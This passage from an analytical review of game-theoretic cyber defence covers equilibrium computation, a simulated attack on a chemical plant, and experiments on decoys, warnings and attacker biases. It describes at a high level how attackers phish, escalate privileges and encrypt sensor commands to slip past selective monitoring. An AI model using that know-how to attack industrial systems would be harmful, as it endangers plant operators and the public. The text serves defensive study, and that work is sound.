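With several stages, Bayes' rule adds another source of nonlinearity. *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* shows how to remove it in a zero-sum game about hiding the real asset, where only the defender has a private type. The defender reinforces one asset at each step while the attacker moves across a map. The paper's linear program finds an equilibrium without iteration.

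The method uses the joint probability of each type and move instead of dividing to get a belief. In the game of striking or waiting, for example, the belief that a quiet user is an attacker is w/(1 + w), which is nonlinear in w. The joint probabilities are 0.5w for a quiet attacker and 0.5 for a quiet employee, both linear in w. Using them in place of the belief multiplies the value of the rest of the game by a constant, so the division is unnecessary.

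Under the zero-sum assumption, the attacker tries to minimize the defender's payoff. The program can therefore represent him with one inequality for each of his moves, which limits her payoff to at most what she would get if he made that move. Without this assumption, the program would also have to make his moves optimal for his own payoff, which would bring the products back.

The equilibrium definition covers only histories that have positive probability, so an equilibrium may include threats at points that nobody reaches. The linear program also grows with the number of histories, because strategies depend on the full history.

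Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel showed in the 1990s that a linear program can find a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game even if both players have private types. The program's size is proportional to the size of the game tree, the diagram of every possible sequence of moves. The same formulation for nonzero-sum games does not give a linear program, and the standard algorithm for solving it can take exponentially long.

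### How hard the problem is

The difficulty of solving nonzero-sum games lies partly in the problem itself. In 2006, Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved that finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD. Every problem in this class has a solution, but following the argument that proves one exists may take exponentially many steps. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou had already shown the same hardness for games with more players. The result applies to Bayesian games because an ordinary game is a Bayesian game with one type per player. It also applies to perfect Bayesian equilibrium, since every such equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

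Finding an equilibrium with particular properties can be even harder. Gilboa and Zemel proved in 1989 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has an equilibrium that gives each player at least a given payoff. A defender looking for her best equilibrium faces this kind of problem. These are worst-case results about how the work grows with the number of actions, and a single stage with two or three actions per player is easy to solve.

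In a multi-stage model, the number of histories is usually the first obstacle to computing an equilibrium. Suppose the players repeat the access-request game, with two types on each side. A full strategy specifies four probabilities after every history, one for each type of each player. The table compares the total number of probabilities with the number for strategies that depend on one of three states, and with the number of one-stage games the public-belief method would have to solve if it used steps of 0.01 for each belief.

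| Stages | Histories | Probabilities, by history | Probabilities, by state | One-stage games, by state and belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 21 | 84 | 28 | 61,207 |
| 10 | 349,525 | 1,398,100 | 112 | 275,428 |

The last two columns grow only in proportion to the number of stages, so adding the beliefs to the state is worthwhile only in long games. Adding more types makes it less worthwhile. A third type on each side raises the number of probabilities by half, but each belief then needs two numbers instead of one, and the number of belief pairs per state rises from 10,201 to about 26.5 million.

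Checking a candidate equilibrium is much easier than finding one, because once the beliefs and the other player's strategy are fixed, each type faces an ordinary decision problem that a single backward pass can solve. Konicki and colleagues wrote separate procedures to check that strategies are optimal, that beliefs follow Bayes' rule, and that beliefs after unexpected events are consistent. A defender with a short game could therefore use the state-only loop to find a candidate and then test it against players who remember the full history. In Huang and Zhu's industrial example, that would mean checking at most 92 histories instead of nine states.

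## A worked case: an attack on a chemical plant

Huang and Zhu tested their model, and the loop that solves it, on the Tennessee Eastman process, a computer model of a chemical plant that engineers use as a benchmark for control systems. They had used the same benchmark in 2018 for the one-sided version of the game. The later study uses the two-sided version, with the same two types on each side as in the access-request game. It involved no real intrusion or human attacker, so the results describe how the players would behave in equilibrium if the payoffs were right.

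The plant turns four gases into two liquid products, G and H. Earlier work on its security mostly looked at how quickly an attacker could shut it down or push it past a safety limit. A shutdown is expensive, but it reveals the attack, so the operators can then fix the weakness. Huang and Zhu instead consider an attacker who makes the plant run badly without setting off an alarm.

### From an email to a sensor

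The game has three stages.

| Stage | State | User's options | Defender's options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Whether reconnaissance gave the attacker useful intelligence | Email employees, managers or fake profiles | Train employees, train managers or train nobody |
| Privilege escalation | Quarantine, an employee's computer or a manager's computer | Request higher privileges or do nothing | Permit or restrict |
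| Sensor tampering | One of four privilege levels | Send commands to the sensors with or without encryption | Monitor selectively or completely |

The emails carry PDF files or shortened links, which ordinary staff also send. The second stage is the access-request game. A user who ends up in quarantine gets the lowest privilege level whatever happens next. A user on a manager's computer can reach a higher level than one on an employee's computer, though less so if the defender restricts his request.

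At the last stage, an attacker encrypts his malicious commands so that selective monitoring cannot read them. Legitimate users also encrypt their commands, for privacy. Complete monitoring, which stores and analyses all the traffic, catches the attacker but costs more.

### Simulated and assigned payoffs

Only the last stage uses the plant simulation. Huang and Zhu measure the plant's hourly profit as

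production rate × share of G in the product × price of G − operating cost.

They then feed the plant false readings from two sensors, which measure the share of G and a liquid flow. Each false reading is either a constant or double the true value. In one run, the attacker doubles both readings, then loses access to the first sensor after 6 hours and to the second after 36. The plant recovers partially about 16 hours after the first loss and fully about 13 hours after the second.

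The average profit over each run gives the value of the plant at each privilege level. These averages depend on how long the run lasts. In the example, the plant returns to normal after about 49 hours, so each hour the run continues after that would make the attack look less harmful.

Huang and Zhu assign values to the other payoffs. For the first two stages, they print only symbols, not the numbers they used. They assume that a sophisticated defender spends more on training and imposes a larger penalty on attackers she has trained her staff to recognise. In the preliminary versions of the study, the payoffs at the computer-network stages were negligible, so the later results depend on values the researchers had to add.

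Some of the assigned payoffs are odd. Suppose the defender trains only the employees and an attacker emails a manager. The attacker gains as much as if she had trained nobody, but the defender loses only the cost of the training. If she had trained nobody, she would have lost the amount he gained. Training the wrong people therefore saves her from the direct loss, so choosing the right people can help her further only by changing where the user goes next.

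The fake profiles are also hard to interpret. They trap the attacker only if he mistakes them for real people, but the game lists emailing them as a separate option, so he knows when he is choosing a fake one. Huang and Zhu give him a "faked reward" for emailing them, which he counts as a real gain when he decides.

Huang and Zhu conclude that the defence reduces the risk to the plant without reducing legitimate users' payoffs. Part of this conclusion follows directly from how the model defines those payoffs. At the first and last stages, a legitimate user's payoff does not depend on the defender's choice, so the defence could not have reduced it there. The defender can reduce it only at the middle stage, by restricting the user's request.

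### Why the attacker turns cautious at 0.5

In the last-stage game, Huang and Zhu find that an attacker attacks less often once he puts the probability that the defender is sophisticated above 0.5. This threshold is like the 0.2 in the access-request game with a hidden defender, and we can see where the 0.5 comes from by putting numbers into their payoff table.

Suppose the plant normally earns 10. An undetected attack at the highest privilege level reduces this to 2, and the attacker gains the difference of 8. Complete monitoring costs 1. If it catches an attack, a primitive defender gets a reward of 5 and a sophisticated one 8, and the attacker loses the same amount. The numbers are illustrative, but the structure is Huang and Zhu's. The defender's payoff comes first.

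| | Attacker encrypts | Attacker does not encrypt | Legitimate user encrypts | Legitimate user does not encrypt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective monitoring | 2, 8 | 10, 0 | 10, 10 | 10, 5 |
| Complete, primitive | 4, −5 | 9, 0 | 9, 10 | 9, 5 |
| Complete, sophisticated | 7, −8 | 9, 0 | 9, 10 | 9, 5 |

Legitimate users always encrypt. A primitive defender who knows that the user is an attacker is indifferent between the two kinds of monitoring when the user attacks with probability 1/3. A sophisticated defender gains more from catching him, so she is indifferent at 1/6.

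Between these rates, the sophisticated defender monitors everything and the primitive one monitors selectively. If d is the probability that the defender is sophisticated, an attack then earns 8(1 − d) − 8d, which is zero at d = 0.5. In general, the threshold is

L / (L + R),

where L is what the attacker gains from an undetected attack and R is what he loses when a sophisticated defender catches him. A threshold of 0.5 therefore means that Huang and Zhu's payoffs make these two amounts equal. If he lost twice as much as he could gain, the threshold would be one third.

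| | d below 0.5 | d above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an attack | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Primitive defender's payoff | 7.33 | 8.67 |
| Sophisticated defender's payoff | 8.33 | 8.67 |

As in the study, the sophisticated defender does better than the primitive one below the threshold, and the two do equally well above it. The primitive defender's bluff therefore works here too, and it saves her the cost of complete monitoring.

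The threshold is d = 0.5, which matches the equal probabilities that Huang and Zhu recommend for players without experience. At this value the attacker is indifferent, and any attack rate from 1/6 to 1/3 is an equilibrium. A small change in the detection reward would move the threshold above or below 0.5 and change the attack rate.

Huang and Zhu also study a primitive defender whose type everybody knows but who does not know the user's type. As attackers become more common, she monitors more and each attacker attacks less. Under Huang and Zhu's table, her payoff should level off, though they describe it as decreasing. With the numbers above, it falls until a third of users are attackers and then stays at 7.33, because beyond that point each attacker attacks less often, which keeps the total number of attacks the same.

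### Results over all three stages

Huang and Zhu found that a sophisticated defender earns up to 56 per cent more over the whole game than a primitive one. They also found that preventing useful reconnaissance raises the defender's payoff by up to 41 per cent and cuts the attacker's by up to 38 per cent.

The percentages are less informative than they look because they depend on what counts as zero. If one defender earns 156 and another earns 100, the first earns 56 per cent more. If both also received 100 from an unrelated business, the difference would be 28 per cent, though neither would have a reason to behave differently. The defender's payoff in the study includes the plant's normal profit, so the same improvement in security would look smaller at a more profitable plant.

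Huang and Zhu interpreted the reconnaissance result differently in an earlier draft, where they reported the same 41 and 38 per cent as the effect of keeping the attacker out of the internal network. In the published version, the same state represents useful reconnaissance. Keeping an attacker out of a network and denying him information about its staff are different measures, and they would probably not have the same value in practice. The safest reading is that the attacker benefits from a favourable start. Both versions take the starting state as given, so the 41 per cent also leaves out the defender's cost of changing it.

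#### What hiding a type is worth

Huang and Zhu compare three situations: both players know each other's types, only the attacker hides his type, or both players hide theirs. The last column gives the largest effect they report, which occurs when a sophisticated defender faces an attacker with useful intelligence.

| Who hides a type | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff | Defender's loss compared with complete information |
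|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Highest | Lowest | $0 |
| The attacker | Lowest | Highest | $55,570 |
| Both | In between | In between | $35,570 |

By hiding her type, the defender reduces her loss by at most $20,000, from $55,570 to $35,570, which is a reduction of 36 per cent. Huang and Zhu give the reduction as 64 per cent in both the draft and the published version, but 64 per cent is the share of the loss that remains.

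It is also unclear why a sophisticated defender gains from secrecy. Huang and Zhu explain that a primitive defender can pass for a sophisticated one, but the $20,000 goes to a defender who is sophisticated. In the last-stage example, hiding her type does not help her. She gets 8.67 if attackers know she is sophisticated, but 8.33 if they think she is probably primitive, because they then attack more often. She catches more of them, but in Huang and Zhu's table the reward for a catch replaces the plant's normal profit instead of adding to it, so she would rather not be attacked.

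This holds whenever the reward for a catch is smaller than the normal profit. With a threshold of 0.5, the reward equals the loss from a successful attack, so it is smaller than the normal profit unless the plant loses money under attack. If the plant stays profitable, the $20,000 must come from how secrecy changes the first two stages, whose payoffs the researchers assigned. The effect could be direct or come through the privileges the attacker ends up with.

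#### Learning and manipulated beliefs

Huang and Zhu also report that updating makes the defender's belief more accurate. When the user is an attacker, the defender's belief that he is one generally rises, and it rises most when her prior was very inaccurate. Bayes' rule guarantees this improvement on average, so the result checks that the calculation works but is not evidence about real networks.

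As the prior probability of an attacker rises, attackers also become less likely to reach the two highest privilege levels. A more suspicious defender can therefore limit the damage before the last stage, although she also refuses some legitimate requests at the second stage.

In another experiment, the attacker takes over the defence system and sets the defender's belief. The defender's payoff rises in steps as this false belief approaches the truth, because she changes her strategy only when the belief crosses certain thresholds. The attacker would therefore gain nothing from a distortion too small to cross a threshold.

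### How far the payoffs can be trusted

The calculation is useful for working out what a set of assumptions implies, but it cannot show that a company would save $20,000 by hiding its tools, because that figure depends on what the attacker wants and how much he minds being caught. Huang and Zhu acknowledge that identifying the players' payoffs and feasible actions is the main challenge of their approach.

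Their sensitivity analysis varies only the primitive defender's reward for catching an attack at the last stage. They do not report how the results change with the cost of training, the value of a successful phishing email or the payoffs from privilege escalation. They also do not compare the equilibrium strategy with a simple rule such as monitoring everything, so we cannot tell from the study how much a defender would gain by solving the game.

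A related case study of a nuclear power plant goes further on both points. Huang (2022), in *AI-Powered System-Scientific Defense for High-Confidence Cyber-Physical Systems*, uses probabilistic risk assessment, an engineering method for estimating how likely failures are, to determine how the plant moves between states, and compares the equilibrium strategy with a baseline. The risk assessment leaves fewer numbers to guess, but it does not show what an attacker wants.

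### Is the last stage too late?

Huang and Zhu conclude that defence at the final stage is usually too late to be effective against a well-prepared attacker. None of their reported experiments tests this directly by removing the defence from one stage at a time. Their sensitivity analysis suggests that this conclusion depends on how good the last-stage defence is.

When the reward for catching an attack is close to zero, an attacker with the highest privileges does the most damage and gains the most. As the reward increases, he becomes more cautious, and the highest privilege level may no longer be best for him. The earlier example shows why. Suppose a primitive defender knows the user is an attacker, and compare an attack at the highest level with one at a lower level that leaves the plant earning 6.

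| Reward for a catch | Attacker, highest level | Defender, highest level | Attacker, lower level | Defender, lower level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 7.33 | 4 | 6 |
| 8 | 0 | 8.67 | 0 | 8 |

Complete monitoring is worthwhile only if the reward exceeds the cost of monitoring plus what the plant would earn under attack. The reward must exceed 3 for the serious attack and 7 for the milder one. With a reward of 5, the defender guards against the serious attack and tolerates the milder one, so the attacker does better with fewer privileges. The defender also does better against the more privileged attacker.

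Defending at the last stage is therefore too late only when detection there is weak or expensive. With a reward of 8, the defender in the example keeps 87 per cent of the plant's normal profit even though the attacker has reached the highest privilege level.

Early defence has a stronger justification when attackers are rare. If one user in a hundred is an attacker, complete monitoring costs 1 for every user but stops an attack by at most one user in a hundred. The reward would have to exceed 102, more than ten times the plant's normal profit, to justify the cost. If suspicious behaviour at the first two stages raised the probability of an attacker to 0.25, a reward above 6 would be enough. But if attackers pool with employees at those stages, the probability is still 0.01 when they reach the sensors.

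## Do real attackers and defenders fit the assumptions?

Even with accurate payoffs, the equilibrium of the plant game would describe real behaviour only if the players knew which types the other side might have, how likely each type is, what each type wants and how it plays. They would also have to update their beliefs correctly and plan ahead. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people attack simulated networks, so it covers attackers much better than defenders.

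### Types that nobody listed

A Bayesian player divides her belief among a list of types. If the user's real type is missing from the list, its prior probability is zero, and Bayes' rule can never raise it. In *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*, Hammar, Li and colleagues (2024) give the example of NotPetya, malware that security researchers in 2017 first took for a version of Petya, a known strain of ransomware. Many organisations responded as they would to extortion, but NotPetya was designed to destroy, and the mistake delayed effective responses.

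A missing type can also leave a defender confident and wrong. Suppose her model has two types: employees, who ask for privileges on 10 per cent of days, and attackers, who ask on 50 per cent. A patient attacker, whose type is missing from the model, asks on 20 per cent of days, or six times in a typical month. If she started with even odds, after that month she would put the probability that he is an attacker at about 1 per cent, because his behaviour is closer to an employee's. Watching him for longer would make her more certain that he is an employee.

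The modeller can always add more types, but each one needs payoffs and a prior, and the list can't include attacks that nobody has imagined. Hammar and colleagues instead study what happens when neither player's list includes the true model. Each player has a conjecture, a probability distribution over possible models of the game, and updates it by Bayes' rule. The player then chooses actions by simulating a few steps ahead under the current conjecture. Hammar and colleagues prove that the conjectures converge to the models that best fit what the player observes. The end point is a variant of Berk-Nash equilibrium, in which each player acts optimally given a conjecture that may be false. This guarantee is limited because the best-fitting model can be wrong, as it is for the patient attacker, whose behaviour best fits the "employee" type.

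They tested the method on a virtual copy of a network with 64 servers, against ten kinds of attacker. It outperformed Snort, a widely used intrusion detection and prevention system, on measures such as the share of attack attempts blocked. But their game is zero-sum, so the attacker gains whenever a false alarm leads the defender to disrupt her own service, and the defender has no private type. The method drops one assumption of Huang and Zhu's model but reintroduces two simplifications which that model avoids.

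### Different beliefs about the same network

Under a common prior, both sides start from the same probabilities. The Tularosa study suggests that even skilled attackers can start with beliefs far from the truth. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed the behaviour of 123 professional red-teamers, people whom organisations hire to attack their own networks. Each spent a day attacking a separate copy of a simulated network with 50 real machines. For about half of the participants, the network also contained 50 decoys, which looked real in a scan but resisted every exploit. The researchers told about half of the participants that there might be deception on the network, whether or not there was any, which gave four groups of 28 to 35 people.

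Although half the machines on the decoy networks were fake, only one participant correctly identified any of them. Of the commands that included a machine's address, 52 per cent were aimed at decoys, about what random choice would produce. Participants who faced decoys targeted 23 real machines on average, compared with 32 for those who did not. Everyone who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful exploit on a real machine. *The Moonraker Study* (2020), another controlled experiment, also found that deception kept participants from completing a data theft.

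The warning about deception had mixed effects. Among participants who faced decoys, those who were warned set off their first decoy alert after 12 minutes on average, and those who weren't after 21. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warned participants went looking for the deception. But only 11 warned participants tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 unwarned ones. The participant who identified some decoys also mistook several real machines for fakes, and wrote that "every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot". Some participants blamed their failures on deception when there was none, although the false warning had no statistically significant effect on their performance.

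These results fit the Bayesian model in one respect: in the model, decoys still protect the network when attackers know the share of decoys. But the group without a warning seems to have treated decoys as very rare when they made up half of the network, which is a problem for the assumption of a common prior. The evidence for the smaller differences between groups is weaker, because the researchers ran many comparisons and reported only the significant ones, so some may be due to chance.

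The hypergames described earlier can represent this kind of misunderstanding. In a first-level hypergame, the players see different games and none of them realises it, while in a second-level hypergame at least one player does. A defender who has installed decoys and knows that intruders do not expect them is playing a second-level hypergame.

Zhang and colleagues give a set of linear equations for a defender who moves first and picks her best strategy. If the equations have a solution, neither side will see anything that casts doubt on its own version of the game. Zhang and colleagues also show that the defender's strategy can withstand a small enough error in her estimate of the attacker's beliefs.

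In the access-request game, attackers could fairly easily discover that they were wrong about defenders. Suppose they believe that half of all defenders are sophisticated when in fact none are. They expect one request in five to fail, but the primitive defenders permit every request. If attackers pooled the results of one request to each of 20 networks, they would find that all 20 had been permitted. If their beliefs were right, the chance of that would be about 1 per cent, so they would have good reason to revise them.

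### Payoffs that the defender cannot see

The plant study had to assign most of its payoffs, and experiments with people do not make the attacker's goals much clearer. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues note that there is no standard measure of success for an attacker, who may care about stealth, speed or what he steals. They let participants decide what was worth reporting. The participants also had less to lose than a criminal, because nothing happened to them if they set off an alert. This may be one reason they approached the decoys so quickly.

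Harsanyi's method allows a type for every possible set of payoffs, but the defender must then assign probabilities to more types. A more practical approach is to find a strategy that does not depend on the payoffs she cannot see.

In the original access-request game, the defender can announce that she will permit 60 per cent of requests. This is a Stackelberg strategy because she commits to it first, and it is robust because her payoff then does not depend on how often attackers ask. She still needs to know her own payoffs, and that employees will ask when more than half of requests succeed.

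The robust rule earns the defender less than permitting everything whenever attackers make up less than 2/7 of users. If one user in a hundred is an attacker, for example, the rule earns her 0.198 per user, compared with 0.97 for permitting everything. She doesn't need a precise prior to choose between the two rules, only a good idea of whether attackers make up more or less than 2/7 of users. On most networks that should be fairly easy to judge.

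### Learning the other side's strategy

To apply Bayes' rule, each player must also know how every type of the other player behaves. In theory the players can work this out by solving the game, but real players would presumably have to learn it. Fictitious play is one model of this learning. Each player assumes that the other will choose each action as often as it has so far, and picks the best response. For example, suppose an attacker gains 2 if a request is permitted and loses 3 otherwise. If the defender has permitted 70 per cent of past requests, the attacker expects 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5 from asking, so he asks.

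*Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* combines this process with Bayesian beliefs about which machines are honeypots. Each machine shows high or low activity. The defender chooses the level for her honeypots, but a normal machine's activity depends on its work. The paper proves that play converges to the best equilibrium for the defender if she keeps varying the share of honeypots slightly around its optimal value, and it supports this result with simulations. To learn this way, real attackers would need a long record of encounters with a defender whose methods stayed much the same, which an intruder who tries a network only once doesn't have.

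*Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception* (Cranford, Tambe and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that shows what people do when they are told the defender's strategy. In the game, 290 online participants played employees trying to steal data from six computers, while two security analysts each monitored one computer at a time. For each computer, the screen showed the reward for attacking it, the penalty for getting caught and the probability that an analyst was monitoring it. After choosing a computer, players sometimes saw a warning that an analyst was monitoring it. They then either attacked or withdrew for a payoff of zero. Each player made 100 such decisions and earned a bonus of two cents per point.

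The warning always appeared when an analyst was watching, and about half the time when nobody was. An algorithm set the rate of false warnings so that attacking after a warning was worth zero on average, the same as withdrawing. A third group also saw how often the warning for each computer was false.

| | Predicted attacks | Observed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 100% | 98.4% |
| Warnings | 33% | 79.4% |
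| Warnings, with the rate of false ones | 33% | 81.1% |

Telling players the rate of false warnings made almost no difference. Both groups that received warnings attacked far more often than predicted. If they always attacked when they saw no warning, they must have ignored roughly 70 per cent of the warnings.

How strongly this result counts against the theory depends on how the prediction treats ties. After a warning, attacking and withdrawing are worth the same, so a player who maximises expected points can do either. The predicted attack rate of 33 per cent holds only if every indifferent player withdraws, which suits the defender. Any rate from 33 to 100 per cent is consistent with maximising expected points. The experiment therefore shows that a defender should not rely on attackers to break ties in her favour, but it does not show that these players were irrational.

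She could break the tie herself by giving fewer false warnings. One computer in the first round had a reward of 8, a penalty of 5 and a 51 per cent chance of being monitored, and the algorithm would show a warning for it 83 per cent of the time. Halving the false warnings would reduce this to 67 per cent and make an attack after a warning worth about −1.9. More people might then withdraw after a warning, but they would also see no warning more often, when an attack always succeeds.

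### Biased updating

Cranford and colleagues explain their participants' choices with a model of memory that does not use Bayes' rule. The model predicts an attack's payoff from the payoffs of similar past attacks, giving more weight to recent and frequent experiences. It also stores its own predictions as memories, so an optimistic prediction makes the next one more optimistic. The researchers see this as a possible source of confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as supporting what one already believes. The model's typical error in predicting the attack rate was 3 to 6 percentage points per round in the ordinary warning condition, and 10 to 15 points when players also saw the rate of false warnings.

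Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suspect confirmation bias in the Tularosa study too. The group that faced decoys without being warned received about 3,000 failure messages from one well-known exploit, nearly three times as many as any other group. The difference was not statistically significant, but it matches pilot studies in which people blamed their tools and their own skills before they doubted the network.

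Correct updating from a bad prior could produce the same behaviour. Suppose an attacker tries five different exploits on a machine, each of which works on 30 per cent of real machines and never on decoys. If all five fail, someone who thought half of the machines were decoys should be 86 per cent sure that this is one. Someone who thought only 1 per cent were decoys should be 6 per cent sure, and might reasonably carry on. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter would have to ask participants what they believed before they started.

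*Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments from a project designed to isolate particular biases. The experiments had 19, 20 and 20 skilled attackers, who each spent two eight-hour days in a simulated company network. In the first and third experiments, the researchers planted triggers for specific biases. For instance, they gave some user accounts names that wrongly suggested administrator privileges, to see whether attackers would assume the privileges without checking. The second experiment had no triggers and served as a comparison. The paper mainly describes the data so that others can analyse them.

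Yang and Zhu (2025), in *Bi-Level Game-Theoretic Planning of Cyber Deception for Cognitive Arbitrage*, want defenders to exploit such biases. "Cognitive arbitrage" is their term for taking advantage of the gap between what the defender knows and what the attacker believes. In their model, the defender knows which deception technique is active, while the attacker gradually works it out. One part of the model calculates how long each technique keeps the defender ahead, and the other calculates when she should switch, given a limited number of switches. The attacker plans using Bayes' rule but may depart from it under time pressure. In a numerical example based partly on the GAMBiT data, well-timed deception raised the defender's calculated total reward by at least 40 per cent, but nobody has yet measured the gain against human attackers.

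A defender who wants to exploit her attacker's biases also has to know which ones he has, because different biases can have opposite effects. Suppose 10 per cent of machines are decoys, and an attacker tries three exploits on one machine, each of which works on half of the real ones. Each failure should double the odds that the machine is a decoy.

| How the attacker updates | Belief that the machine is a decoy after three failures |
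|---|---|
| Correctly | 0.47 |
| Ignores how rare decoys are | 0.89 |
| Multiplies the odds by √2 instead of 2 | 0.24 |

The attacker in the last row underreacts to evidence against his first impression, so he wastes more time on decoys. The one who ignores the base rate soon gives up on decoys, but also on real machines that resist him. A defender who wants to keep intruders busy would prefer the first mistake, and one who wants them to leave would prefer the second.

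### Planning ahead

None of these experiments tests the multi-stage model's central prediction, that attackers hold back to look harmless later for as long as doing so benefits them. The Tularosa study had no human defenders, and Cranford and colleagues fixed the monitoring schedule in advance, so participants had no reason to build up trust.

However, the prediction does not require every attacker to plan ahead. In the game of striking or waiting with a defender known to be primitive, a population of 100 users includes 50 attackers, 30 of whom strike immediately. If up to 30 attackers are too short-sighted to wait, the others can adjust so that the total striking immediately is still 30. A larger number changes the outcome. If 40 attackers always strike, the other ten all wait, and a defender who knows this permits every request, which raises her average payoff from −0.2 to −0.1. If she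 does not know this and keeps permitting 80 per cent of requests, her payoff stays at −0.2.

### AI agents as players

Software agents might fit some of the assumptions better than people do, since a programmer can make an agent apply Bayes' rule and look many moves ahead. Agents built on large language models are harder to classify. In *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI*, Zhu (2025) points out that these agents produce actions in response to text rather than maximising a fixed payoff. In his model, each player therefore chooses a prompt, and the language model turns the prompt and the player's private information into action probabilities. In an "LLM-Nash equilibrium", neither player can gain by switching to another available prompt.

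This weakens the assumption that players choose the best action, but they still have to choose the best prompt, which requires knowing how the other side's model will respond. Zhu illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors, using made-up probabilities. The pair of prompts he suggests as a possible equilibrium is not one, because with his numbers the defender would gain 0.02 by switching to a different prompt. The two prompts that make both players randomise evenly do form an equilibrium, which is also the game's ordinary Nash equilibrium.

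*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) models AI agents on both sides of an online fraud. A scammer's agent talks to someone who may be a real victim or a defender's agent posing as one to obtain details of the accounts that receive stolen money. The private type is therefore on the defender's side. After each exchange, the scammer updates its belief about which it faces by Bayes' rule and decides whether to continue.

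The researchers simulated 2,000 conversations for each setting by running the equations, so the results do not show how actual language models behave. The structure draws on a real deployment with more than 2,600 conversations, and the researchers calibrated two of the scammer's costs to it, but most of the other numbers are assumptions. When baiting agents made up 30 per cent of contacts, 23 per cent of the conversations with them produced account details. Scamming became unprofitable once the agents' share passed a point between 55 and 60 per cent. The intelligence collected peaked at a share of about 45 per cent, because scammers give up sooner when they expect more baiting agents.

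The simulation satisfies the updating assumption by construction, but the other assumptions are still open to question. For example, the scammer is assumed to know the true share of baiting agents. A scammer who underestimated it would probably stay in conversations longer and reveal more accounts. The payoffs are also uncertain. Satyam and colleagues argue that their qualitative results need only four conditions, but three of these compare a reward to the defender with a gain or cost to the scammer. Multiplying all of one player's payoffs by ten could reverse such a comparison without changing how either player behaves.

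Satyam and colleagues also conclude that the defender benefits when both sides improve at the same pace. On their "equal" path, the quality of the defender's imitation rises to 0.25, 0.5 and then 0.75, while the scammer's ability to detect it rises to 0.1, 0.25 and then 0.5. The defender is ahead at every step, so the result does not show what happens when the two keep pace. They describe their findings as evidence about incentives, not as predictions.

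### The model as a guide to design

A model that predicts behaviour poorly may still help a defender choose a good strategy. Zhu defends equilibrium analysis on these grounds as a tool for assessing risks and designing defences, but thinks it is less suitable when encounters are brief and the players are still learning. The experiment by Cranford and colleagues gives this view some support. Its warnings came from a game-theoretic algorithm that predicted people's responses very poorly, yet the warnings still reduced attacks from 98 to about 80 per cent.

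The defence works best for strategies whose value does not depend on the prediction, such as permitting 60 per cent of requests in the access-request game. The value of the primitive defender's bluff does depend on it. When users think half of all defenders are sophisticated, she permits every request because she expects attackers to ask only 20 per cent of the time.

| How often attackers ask | Permit everything | Permit 60 per cent |
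|---|---|---|
| 20% (predicted) | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 40% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 60% | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100% | −0.5 | 0.1 |

The bluff is worth trying only if attackers ask less than 40 per cent of the time. The defender cannot see which users are attackers, but she can count requests. If half of her users are legitimate and all of them ask, the model predicts that 60 per cent of all users will ask. If the figure rises above 70 per cent, attackers are asking more than 40 per cent of the time and she should abandon the bluff.

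Equilibrium is also a poor guide when a defender has good data on how attackers behave. In 2019, Cooney and colleagues fitted a model to people's responses to warnings in an online insider-attack game, and used it to design a new warning scheme. In experiments with human players, more people heeded the new warnings, and the defender did better than with the best existing scheme designed for rational attackers. Few defenders have data like these about their attackers, and online volunteers playing for small bonuses may be a poor substitute for real attackers.
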